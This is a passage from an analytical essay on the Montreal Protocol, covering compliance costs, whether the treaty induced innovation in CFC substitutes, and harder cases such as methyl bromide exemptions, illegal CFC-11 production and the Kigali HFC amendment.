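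Both treat a country as if it were one person weighing costs and benefits. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries between the groups that would gain from it and those that would lose, and much less on the fear of free riding. Some facts Sunstein reports fit this view. In 2006, California adopted limits roughly as strict as Kyoto's, which a state worried mainly about free riders would not have done, since its own cuts could hardly affect its climate.

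European policy on ozone also fits this pattern. Europeans presumably had much to gain from preventing skin cancer too, yet the European Community resisted CFC controls for years. CFC exports were important to Britain, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. By 1990 the company had seen the commercial potential of substitutes, and the Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

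If this view is right, who bears c matters as well as how large it is. A cost spread over everyone who buys a refrigerator provokes less resistance than the same cost borne by a few coal towns. CFC producers would also be partly compensated, because quotas would raise the price of the remaining supply. The EPA expected the higher prices to transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from buyers to producers by 2000.

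Still, the Senate's resolution objected specifically to leaving out developing countries. That objection may sometimes have been a cover for protecting American coal and oil, but it was also reasonable to worry about free riding under a treaty that set no limits on China's emissions.

### What compliance cost in the event

Some early forecasts of the cost of restricting CFCs were low. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), a study for the RAND Corporation, estimated that holding American production at its 1980 level would cost at most $342 million over the decade. A forecast of unclear origin, attributed to 1983, had CFC prices rising by 500% to 1,000%. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that the complete phase-out due in 1996 would cost between $44.5 billion and $99.4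 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that the main chemical substitutes would cost two to three times as much as CFCs.

CFC prices did rise steeply, partly because Congress wanted them to. According to ILSR's *CFC Phaseout*, a federal tax that began in 1990 at about twice the price of the chemicals had raised their price sixfold by 1996. This 500% rise was at the bottom of the 1983 range, and the United States still completed the phase-out on time. A sixfold price is a much smaller burden than it sounds if most users can switch to something else, and the tax transferred money to the government without using up resources.

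Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the cost of each further cut with estimates based on actual market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for the two most common CFCs and slightly too low for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988, the month of EPA's analysis, appear to have been too low, which casts doubt on Sunstein's remark that the cost turned out even lower than the $21 billion expected. But at a 2% discount rate, EPA could have been wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

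In developing countries, costs fell as the phase-out went on. Norman, DeCanio and Fan (2007), in *Opportunities and Challenges for the 20th Anniversary of the Montreal Protocol*, analysed over 2,000 projects paid for by the treaty's fund. After allowing for the type of use, they found that the cost of eliminating a tonne fell by about $420 a year, compared with a typical cost of $8,300 to $10,000. They conclude that the phase-out was much less disruptive than people had feared. Some firms saved money. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* describes a J.C. Penney shop in Georgia that cut its energy bill by $66,500 a year when it modernised its cooling, although better lighting produced part of the saving.

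People often cite CFCs as an example of a general rule that environmental regulation costs less than expected. A survey in the magazine The American Prospect found a dozen cases with both forecast and actual costs, and in all but one the forecast was at least double the actual cost. But Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked at 25 rules and found forecasts that were too high for 12 and too low for 6. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rule had reduced pollution by less than planned, so the benefits were probably lower too. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2017) reports only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

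The ozone treaty also had a large climate benefit that EPA's total barely includes. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and Norman and colleagues calculate that by 2007 the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions by about five times as much as full compliance with Kyoto's first targets would. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an institute that campaigns for faster climate action, estimates the savings to society at $2 trillion to $9.5 trillion, depending on the value placed on avoided carbon emissions.

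Nobody can check the $325 billion estimate for Kyoto, because the United States never tried to comply. The countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits. Many of the targets were easy. Russia had promised only to stay at its 1990 level, and Sunstein reports that its emissions were 38.5% below that level by 2003. German emissions had already fallen by more than 8% when Germany accepted its target, mainly because East German industry had collapsed. Canada's target was 6% below its 1990 level, but its emissions were 24% above that level in 2003, and it later withdrew. This pattern supports the argument's third premise, that high costs held back cooperation on climate, better than the American figures do.

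Credits also turned out to be fairly cheap. Norman and colleagues report prices of roughly $2 to $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide for credits from individual projects in 2004 and 2005, and about $20 for European permits dated December 2008. Prices would have been higher with the United States in the market. In 2004 the country emitted about 1.3 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than a 7% cut from 1990 would have allowed. Even at $20 a tonne, covering that gap would have cost $26 billion a year. Two years of that would have exceeded EPA's lower estimate for nine decades of CFC control, even after adjusting for inflation.

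## Whether CFC substitutes came before the treaty or because of it

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, no company sold a suitable replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, introduced its first replacements in 1991. If producers had essentially solved the problem before 1987, the treaty only ratified a change that was already cheap, which is the premise of the argument from ozone to AI. If they solved it because of the treaty, the low cost was partly a result of cooperation and can't fully explain why governments cooperated.

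Sunstein leans towards the view that substitutes came before the treaty. He writes that American industry began to favour controls in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes, though he adds that its reasons remain unclear. Dugoua attributes a similar view to the economist Geoffrey Heal. In *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (2012), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. says more bluntly that innovation preceded the treaty, and he uses this to argue against relying on binding emission targets to speed up clean energy.

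Benedick, the chief American negotiator, held the opposite view. He wrote that the treaty was moving industry in directions people had considered impossible two years earlier, although Dugoua notes that he cited only newspaper and trade-magazine articles for this. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of ozone policy, claims more precisely that the advances that showed the alternatives were viable "all came after, not before, the political decision" to halve CFC use, and that companies pursued them because they expected regulation. The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) reproduces his claim.

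### What the companies did from 1974 to 1990

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other products. Spray cans accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, and alternatives such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants needed hardly any research. Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and almost every American company had switched before the 1978 ban. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's spray-can industry switched too.

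CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, air conditioning, insulating foam and solvents. The most promising chemicals were close relatives of CFCs. HCFCs have hydrogen in place of some of the chlorine, and most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. HFCs contain no chlorine. In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Pielke points out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, by 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, explain in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that all the replacements the company had found by the late 1970s proved too toxic or too expensive.

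DuPont stopped work on substitutes in 1980 or 1981. The German trade magazine Die Kälte gives customers' lack of interest as the reason. Manufacturers thought the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained on sale. New regulation also seemed unlikely, and it looked even less likely after the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% in 1982 and 1983.

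The pressure returned when scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. In the summer of 1986, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. One of them also believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits, and industry conceded it could develop substitutes within five years. Forecasts put the substitutes' price at five to ten times that of the two main CFCs. In 1987 a team of experts from five countries, working for EPA, estimated the substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.

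Around 1980, companies gave up on substitutes that they expected to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In 1986 and 1987, they committed to substitutes that were expected to cost three to ten times as much. Different people made these estimates, perhaps for different chemicals, but they don't suggest that substitutes had become cheaper. This makes it hard to attribute the companies' change of position to a breakthrough. The main change was that governments now seemed likely to restrict CFCs.

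DuPont resumed its research and, to speed up the work, offered other producers its earlier findings on eight compounds. In March 1988, six months after the signing, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the company was relying heavily on HFC-134a, which faced at least five more years of safety tests. Another of its compounds, meant for cleaning electronics, had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont warned in another Los Angeles Times report (1988) that if the alternatives were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in the breeze.

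Other uses changed faster. In January 1988 AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a cleaning fluid, made from plant extracts, that could replace half of all CFC-113 use within a year. In May the American food-packaging industry agreed to give up CFC-12 within a year, partly by switching to HCFC-22, which factories already made on a large scale. By January 1989 recycling equipment could roughly halve the emissions from servicing car air conditioners. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of that year, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*, and the first products followed in 1991.

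For refrigerants, this order of events favours Parson. Pielke cites more than 20 patent applications that DuPont made "immediately before and after" the signing. If these are largely the 20 that its researchers had filed by the end of 1989, many probably came after the signing. He also relays an email from someone who was a lawyer for a car-parts trade association in 1987. The lawyer recalls that the industry knew substitutes existed, but that they would cost more and probably work slightly less well. Yet in March 1988 the car makers' association was still asking for a phase-out slow enough for alternatives to be developed. Both can be right if the lawyer meant that chemists could make the substitutes and the car makers meant that nobody could yet supply them.

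The case for Pielke's view is stronger for the other uses. Willi and colleagues, one of whom was the atmospheric scientist on DuPont's 1986 team, argue that governments could have made large cuts from 1975 with existing technology. They estimate that manufacturers could have removed 97% of the CFCs from spray cans and half from rigid foam, and that better servicing could have saved a quarter of what remained. But outside the few countries that banned CFC sprays, companies mostly left these savings unused for more than ten years, so having a substitute was not enough to make them use it.

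### Patents and articles before and after 1987

Dugoua was the first to test quantitatively whether the treaty led to induced innovation, which is research prompted by a rule or price that makes the old way of doing things more expensive. The study first circulated in 2021, was revised in 2023, and appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

Dugoua began with 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a 1988 report on how the candidates would affect health and the environment, and two from the books by Benedick and Parson. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. She used patents as a proxy for invention and articles as a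 proxy for scientific knowledge. She dated each patent by when its application was filed, since the patent office may take years to grant it.

The counts are low and fairly flat until 1987 and then climb steeply. But inventors might have been patenting more chemicals of every kind by then. Dugoua therefore drew a comparison group from an American list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these chemicals in ways similar to the substitutes, but they have nothing to do with ozone. She picked the 28 whose trend before 1987 was closest to that of the substitutes. Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes, assuming the two would have moved in parallel without the treaty.

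By this method, the average substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of almost 400% from the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year. Scientific articles rose by more than 500%, from about two a year. The effect is statistically clear from 1989 for patents and from 1990 for articles, a plausible delay if the research began in 1987. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year in the three years after it.

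These figures count a patent five times if it mentions five of the molecules. As a check, Dugoua treated all 14 as a single unit and compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted average of pollutants that matches the substitutes' record before the treaty. The estimated rise is then much smaller, about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The first method implies 294 extra patents a year and the second only 84. Double counting probably explains only part of this gap, since it raises the total from 3,270 patents to 5,999, which is less than double, while the first estimate is more than three times the second. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, although even the lower estimate means that patenting more than doubled.

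The increase in patents does not seem to have been unusually large for the expected rise in prices. Dugoua compares the 135% rise in patents with a 1983 forecast that CFC prices would rise by 500% to 1,000%. That is a 0.14% to 0.27% increase in patents for each 1% increase in price, which is within the range that other research has found for energy patents and energy prices. The comparison is rough because the price forecast is rough.

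The rise in patents could also be misleading if companies were only revealing old work. European officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes. Dugoua reasons that a company with a finished invention would have rushed to patent it before a competitor could once the treaty made it valuable, so patents should have jumped in the months after the signing. Monthly counts rose gradually instead. Producers would also have struggled to keep such work secret, because they had to test new compounds with customers such as electronics manufacturers. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

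DuPont and Allied, the two largest American producers, probably had a head start. In the weeks after the treaty was signed, they applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily. But most of their patents on the substitutes date from after 1989, so this early work was a small part of the total.

### How a modest treaty led to a strict one

If Barrett's model is right, the treaty should hardly have changed what companies did. Dugoua reconciles the model with her results by distinguishing between low costs and costs that people expect to be low. In 1987 the first cuts were cheap because users could recycle CFCs, prevent leaks and switch to existing chemicals in a few applications. Deeper cuts required new refrigerants, and nobody knew what they would cost. The 50% target was roughly what industry thought it could achieve if it invested enough in research.

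The target was modest, but the trade restrictions made it binding. It also put competing producers on an equal footing, so a company that invested in substitutes had less reason to fear cheap CFCs from its rivals. Dugoua then adds to the model the assumption that the more states cut in one period, the less further cuts cost in the next.

Suppose that in the earlier example of ten states with b = 3, a first round of cuts costs each state 2 and a second round would cost 8. Every state makes the first cuts, but few would make the second. If research prompted by the first round lowers the cost of the second to 2.5, every state will make those cuts too. If the cost falls only to 4, the states will also need something like the ozone treaty's trade penalties.

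The treaty did become stricter as substitutes developed:

| Agreement | Limit on rich countries' CFCs | Chemicals added | State of the substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 | The main CFCs, and halons (used against fires) | New refrigerants at least five years away |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Other CFCs, methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride | 20 DuPont patents filed on HFC refrigerants |
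| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide | First DuPont HFC refrigerants on sale |

Negotiators failed to agree on a full ban in 1987. DuPont's announcement the following March made one look more feasible, and the head of EPA called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. The same year, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics to advise on tightening the treaty. The technology panel included people from companies that had promised to stop using the chemicals, so the governments got advice from engineers working on the problem. By July 1989, UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) listed a complete phase-out of CFCs among the options.

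Regulation can also discourage research if companies think the substitute will be regulated next. When Congress considered limiting HCFCs in 1990, DuPont argued that even the possibility of limits would deter investment in them. Congress adopted limits anyway, and two years later the Copenhagen amendment brought HCFCs under the treaty.

### Other explanations for the rise in patents

Dugoua's comparison shows a change around 1987 for CFC substitutes that did not occur for other industrial chemicals. It can't easily separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science, because the two developed together. Within weeks of the signing, aircraft measurements linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont decided to stop making CFCs less than a week later, although the treaty required only a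 50% cut. NOAA, the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, connects the later tightening of the treaty with both firmer science and substitutes.

Dugoua tested one way the ozone hole might have mattered, through pressure from consumers. Six of the 14 molecules went only into industrial applications that consumers never see, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these rose sharply too, so public alarm is unlikely to be the main explanation. But the test does not rule out that companies concluded from the science that strict national laws were coming with or without a treaty. Some people in the industry already expected such laws in 1986.

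The estimates also cover everything that followed the signing, including ratification, the two amendments and the American law of 1990, so they measure the effect of a series of rules that began with the 1987 treaty. A summary for policymakers on the website of Dugoua's research centre attributes almost all the science and innovation on CFC substitutes to these rules. That claim is too strong, given what DuPont had already learned in the 1970s.

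Patent counts also don't measure costs, since a company can patent a process without being able to run it cheaply. Many of the most cited patents in the sample are for medicines, such as an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a. The forecasts Hammitt checked suggest that expected costs for the two most common CFCs had already fallen by August 1988, before most of the new patents appeared. The later research may have kept actual costs from rising well above those expectations, but patent counts cannot show this.

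The 14 molecules were also only part of the solution. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar compounds. They attribute the rest to different methods, better containment or doing without. Electronics companies, for example, did not wait for DuPont's substitute for CFC-113. They switched to water-based cleaning or to ways of making circuit boards that need no cleaning. "The writing was on the wall," one environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe. Dugoua's counts miss much of this work, so in this respect they may understate how much innovation the rules caused.

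The main limit on what the ozone case can show is that the chemistry was old. The first patents on HCFCs and HFCs date from the 1930s, and chemists knew that a close replacement for a CFC would have to resemble it but contain less chlorine. They still had to find out whether the compounds were toxic, how to make them in bulk, and which lubricants and equipment would work with them. Pielke argues that if companies started in 1986 and had viable substitutes within three years, the problem was technologically trivial and has even less to teach us about climate. Parson claimed only that nobody had yet shown the alternatives to be viable, not that companies started from nothing. But Pielke is right that they were close to a solution. The treaty prompted companies to finish a search when they already had a good idea of the answer. This is weak evidence that a treaty could produce a substitute when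 nobody knows what it would be.

Pielke himself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the issue a chicken-and-egg situation. She wrote that "without regulation there could be no substitutes", but that many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees some truth in the idea that regulation forces companies to innovate, but thinks that companies set the limits within which governments could act. For refrigerants, the dependence does seem to have run both ways. Governments would have found it much harder to sign if industry had insisted that substitutes were impossible, and industry had shown around 1980 that it would not finish developing them without the prospect of regulation.

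The first premise of the argument should therefore say that in 1987 states expected affordable substitutes for CFCs. The new refrigerants were never going to be cheap per kilogram, but they were affordable because refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Even a tenfold increase in its cost would not have put many buyers off. The second premise should say that states had to expect low costs before they would agree to a phase-out, but that the binding rules they had already adopted helped bring those costs down.

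## What counts as a substitute: harder cases under the ozone treaty

Strawberry growers, asthma patients and foam factories also depended on ozone-depleting chemicals, and some of them had much worse alternatives than refrigerator makers did. One treaty covered all these uses, with the same members, much the same trade restrictions and the same fund for poorer countries. Comparing these uses is therefore a better way to learn how substitutes affect cooperation than comparing ozone with climate, where almost everything differs.

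How good a substitute is depends on four things:

1. whether it does the same job
2. how much more it costs
3. how soon people can use it
4. what harm it does itself

The substitute's performance, price and timing determine the cost of restraint, c, which stays high until the substitute is available. Any harm the substitute causes reduces the benefit, b. In the wood stove example, the neighbours gain less if the new boiler also gives off fumes.

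### Spray cans and inhalers

A can of hairspray and an asthma inhaler both use a pressurised gas to push out a fine mist. In hairspray, propane and butane work about as well as CFCs and cost less, and their main drawback is that they are flammable. Companies were already selling sprays that used them in the 1970s. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries banned CFCs in most sprays years before there was a treaty. The European Community could have used the same propellants, but in 1980 it asked its members only for a 30% cut. Having a substitute that did well on all four counts made it easy for governments to act alone, though not all of them did.

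Patients breathe in an inhaler's propellant, so companies could not use propane. They had to show that HFC-134a was safe to inhale, reformulate the drugs and run clinical trials. Much of this work was unfinished when the rich countries' ban on CFC production took effect in 1996, so the parties exempted inhalers as an "essential use". Regulators withdrew the CFC versions gradually as they approved replacements. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, a common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. Many American patients then paid more because the replacements were still under patent.

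The exemption for inhalers lasted more than ten years but caused fairly little conflict. Inhalers used a very small share of all CFCs, so the delay did little damage, and governments could see that replacements were coming.

Inhaler manufacturers are now changing propellants again, because HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas. The first inhaler with a less warming propellant has gone on sale in Britain, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. At least ten companies seem to be developing others. The panel worries that small manufacturers in poorer countries lack the licences, money and regulatory expertise to switch.

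### Methyl bromide in farming

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills fungi, weeds, insects and worms. Growers inject it about two feet into the soil before planting, and 50% to 95% of it eventually escapes into the air, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. The alternatives include other fumigants, steam and growing plants without soil. Most of them work only for some pests, crops or soils, so they are partial substitutes.

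The parties brought methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses", where losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* mentions DuPuis and Gareau's objection that the treaty's experts looked at disruption to industry (c in the model) without weighing it against the damage to health and the environment (b).

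The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists what rich countries requested and received:

| Tonnes of methyl bromide | Requested for 2005 | Approved for 2005 | Approved for 2008 | Approved for 2011 | Approved for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,754 | 9,553 | 5,356 | 2,055 | 235 |
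| European Union | 5,754 | 4,393 | 245 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1,117 | 1,089 | 861 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 748 | 748 | 444 | 240 | 0 |
| Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland | 331 | 267 | 85 | 48 | 35 |
| **Total** | 18,704 | 16,050 | 6,990 | 2,343 | 270 |

The United States received about 60% of the total for 2005. Its largest uses, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*, were tomatoes, strawberries, peppers, and crops in the melon and cucumber family. In 2003 and 2004 the treaty had limited the country to 30% of its 1991 consumption of roughly 25,500 tonnes, or about 7,650 tonnes a year. In 2005, when the limit was supposed to be zero, American companies produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses, almost as much as the earlier limit had allowed.

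The requests caused an open dispute in March 2004 between European Union negotiators, who were committed to the 2005 deadline, and 13 industrialised countries that wanted exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2004). But European growers wanted exemptions too. Ten member states sent the European Commission requests for 4,472 tonnes, more than half of it for Italy. The Commission found in its *Commission Decision* that adequate alternatives were available and had become more common since the states drew up their requests.

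The European Union received its last methyl bromide exemption for 2008, and the United States for 2016. Italian and Spanish growers had used the chemical on much the same crops as Americans, including tomatoes, strawberries and peppers. Soils, climates and pesticide approvals differ between countries, but the quality of the substitutes probably doesn't explain the whole eight-year gap.

Governments also appear to have requested more than growers needed. In 2005 American growers and other users applied 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes approved, and Europeans 2,530 of 4,393. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for the following year, although the rules allowed new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, from an environmental group that fought the exemptions, blames the Bush administration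 for catering to a few chemical companies and a small farm lobby. The treaty's experts point out that private stocks may not be available to the growers who need them. That may explain part of the gap, but with stocks this large, it is hard to believe that the United States needed 7,600 tonnes of new supply.

Even so, the exemptions shrank nearly every year. Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa received exemptions for 388 tonnes for 2016, after the deadline for developing countries. By 2023 only South Africa still had one, for 19 tonnes. One of the last requests was for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Other countries' strawberry nurseries had switched from methyl bromide to other fumigants, but the island's government did not allow these because of concerns about groundwater, so methyl bromide stayed in use there. The panel received no requests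 in 2026.

A separate exemption covers the fumigation of traded goods, such as logs, to stop pests from spreading. It has no end date, and countries used about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide this way in 2024. The concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling. For routine treatment before shipping, as opposed to quarantine against particular pests, the panel thinks several alternatives are safer and work at least as well. Many exporters still use methyl bromide because the treaty doesn't require them to stop.

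### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

Factories used CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. All countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010. But in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, announced that annual emissions from 2014 to 2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes, or about 25%, above the 2002 to 2012 average. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They haven't located the source of the rest.

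Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so higher emissions alone don't prove that anyone was making more of it. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) concluded that factories had produced CFC-11 after the ban. They estimate that by 2019 eastern China had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11, mostly in foam, than before 2013.

Foam makers had a substitute that worked, HCFC-141b, and many had switched to it. But limits on HCFCs in developing countries began in 2013, and Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* suggests that some producers did not want to move on to the next generation of chemicals. CFC-11 was probably cheaper for them. The new limits may not be the whole reason, since NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* dates the unexpected emissions from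 2012, a year earlier.

The Chinese government responded with a crackdown. It announced six new laboratories able to test foam for banned chemicals and proposed heavier penalties, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, and eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, according to Science News. Park and colleagues think the decline came soon enough to avoid any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

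Companies did the cheating here, and there is little sign that their government wanted them to. Giving up CFC-11 cost China as a whole very little, but even a modest saving was tempting to a small foam factory that competed on price and was unlikely to be inspected. A substitute can therefore be cheap enough for a state to sign a treaty but too expensive to stop some of its companies from breaking it.

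CFC-11 has no natural source, so scientists could detect unexpected emissions from air samples, and monitoring stations downwind helped them narrow down the location. The announcement still came about six years after the unexpected emissions began. The monitoring network also has gaps. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed new monitoring stations and measures against illegal trade, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, they could not agree on either.

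### Substitutes that do harm themselves

HCFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. They do much less damage to the ozone layer, and the parties always meant them to be temporary, but most are strong greenhouse gases. In *Strengthening the Montreal Protocol*, Kaniaru, Shende and colleagues (2007) warned that the use of HCFC-22, the most common one, was growing far faster than expected in developing countries. Making HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, a by-product that warms the planet 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Kaniaru and colleagues projected that by 2015 emissions of the two gases would cancel out roughly all of the emission cut required by the Kyoto Protocol.

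The Kyoto Protocol was making this worse. Factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, and the credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, so companies had a reason to make more HCFC-22 just to destroy more HFC-23. HFC-23 destruction projects supplied 52% of the project-based carbon credits traded in 2006.

A rule against all HCFCs also had a drawback for the climate. HCFC-123, which cools large buildings, does negligible damage to ozone and causes little warming. Kaniaru and colleagues argued that banning it would push owners towards chillers that use more electricity. They wanted the treaty to judge each substitute by its total effect.

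In September 2007 the parties brought the developing countries' deadline for HCFCs forward from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Opinio Juris' *Montreal versus Kyoto* noted that developing countries had been unenthusiastic about the idea only months earlier. China allowed no production of HCFC-141b for 2026. The growing scarcity of this foam chemical may have led some factories to return to CFC-11. The technical panel says that producers of newer foam chemicals have increased their capacity, which should make another return to CFC-11 less likely.

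HFCs don't deplete ozone, so they solved the original problem. But many of them are thousands of times as warming as carbon dioxide, and by 2016 the world's use of them was growing by 10% to 15% a year, partly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. That October, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs too. This was the first time they had used the treaty against chemicals that don't damage the ozone layer.

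Under the Kigali Amendment, rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India starts later and must reach 85% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that these cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. They include the United States, China and India. Global production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets.

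The United States has meanwhile relaxed some of its own rules. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), issued in May, allows new supermarket refrigeration to use refrigerants up to 1,400 times as warming as carbon dioxide until 2032. The earlier rule would have set the limit at 150 or 300 times from 2027. The change delays deadlines for particular kinds of equipment but leaves the national cap on HFC supply in place.

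EPA warned that under the old rule grocers could not have afforded equipment to keep food cold. But it expects the delay to save only $976 million by 2050, less than $3 per American. Chemnick (2026) points out in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* that this estimate fully counts only the lower purchase price of older equipment. It leaves out the losses of American manufacturers that had already invested in replacements. One of them, HillPhoenix, had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia. California sued over the delay in July, after manufacturers and environmental groups had already sued.

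The next substitutes may have the same trouble. Many of the newest refrigerants and foam chemicals cause little warming, but they belong to a large family of fluorine compounds called PFAS, some of which persist in the environment almost indefinitely. In a March 2026 draft opinion, a European Union committee recommended that the Union restrict PFAS. European supermarkets increasingly avoid the problem by using carbon dioxide as a refrigerant, since the small amount in a cooling system does negligible harm.

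### What the differences between uses show

Governments acted early and alone where substitutes were good, as with spray cans. Where substitutes were late or partial, states sought exemptions, and where the old chemical was still cheaper, some producers cheated. No state left the treaty over any of these uses. The exemptions probably helped, because they removed the most expensive part of restraint for a few years and let a government protect its tomato growers while staying in the treaty. But they also meant that the other parties had to accept the use of thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide that they had agreed to eliminate.

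This fits only loosely with the view that poor substitutes make cooperation harder. Europe resisted a ban on CFC sprays that would have cost it very little, and the United States has delayed HFC rules to save a few dollars per person. The record of exemptions also makes substitutes look worse than they were, because a government could get an exemption only by stating that no feasible alternative existed.

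The uses differed in other ways too. Inhalers were a tiny use, and their users attracted sympathy. American methyl bromide went largely to organised growers with influence in Washington, and Chinese foam came from scattered factories that were hard to inspect. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of the substitute from the effects of size and politics.

The hard cases also came up mostly after the treaty was well established. By then, a state that quit the treaty over its methyl bromide rules would have put its trade in many other chemicals at risk. Negotiators who started with a hard case would not have had that leverage over reluctant states.

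Above all, the hard cases were a small share of all uses. Rich countries stopped making halon 1301, which puts out fires in aircraft cargo holds, more than 30 years ago, but airlines still have no complete replacement. They rely on recycled stock, which the technical panel expects to run out in 2035, give or take four years. A treaty can still work with a few such exceptions if everyone else has switched. By contrast, when governments began negotiating over carbon dioxide in the 1990s, power stations, cars, ships and steelworks were all hard cases.

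## Whether cheaper solar, wind and batteries eased climate cooperation

Fossil fuels have since become much easier to replace in power stations and cars. Electricity from new solar plants cost 89% less in 2025 than in 2010, and the price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by about as much. If expensive substitutes held back climate cooperation, as the argument's third premise implies, cooperation should have become easier over those years. This is only a rough test, because much else changed over the same period.

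### The price record

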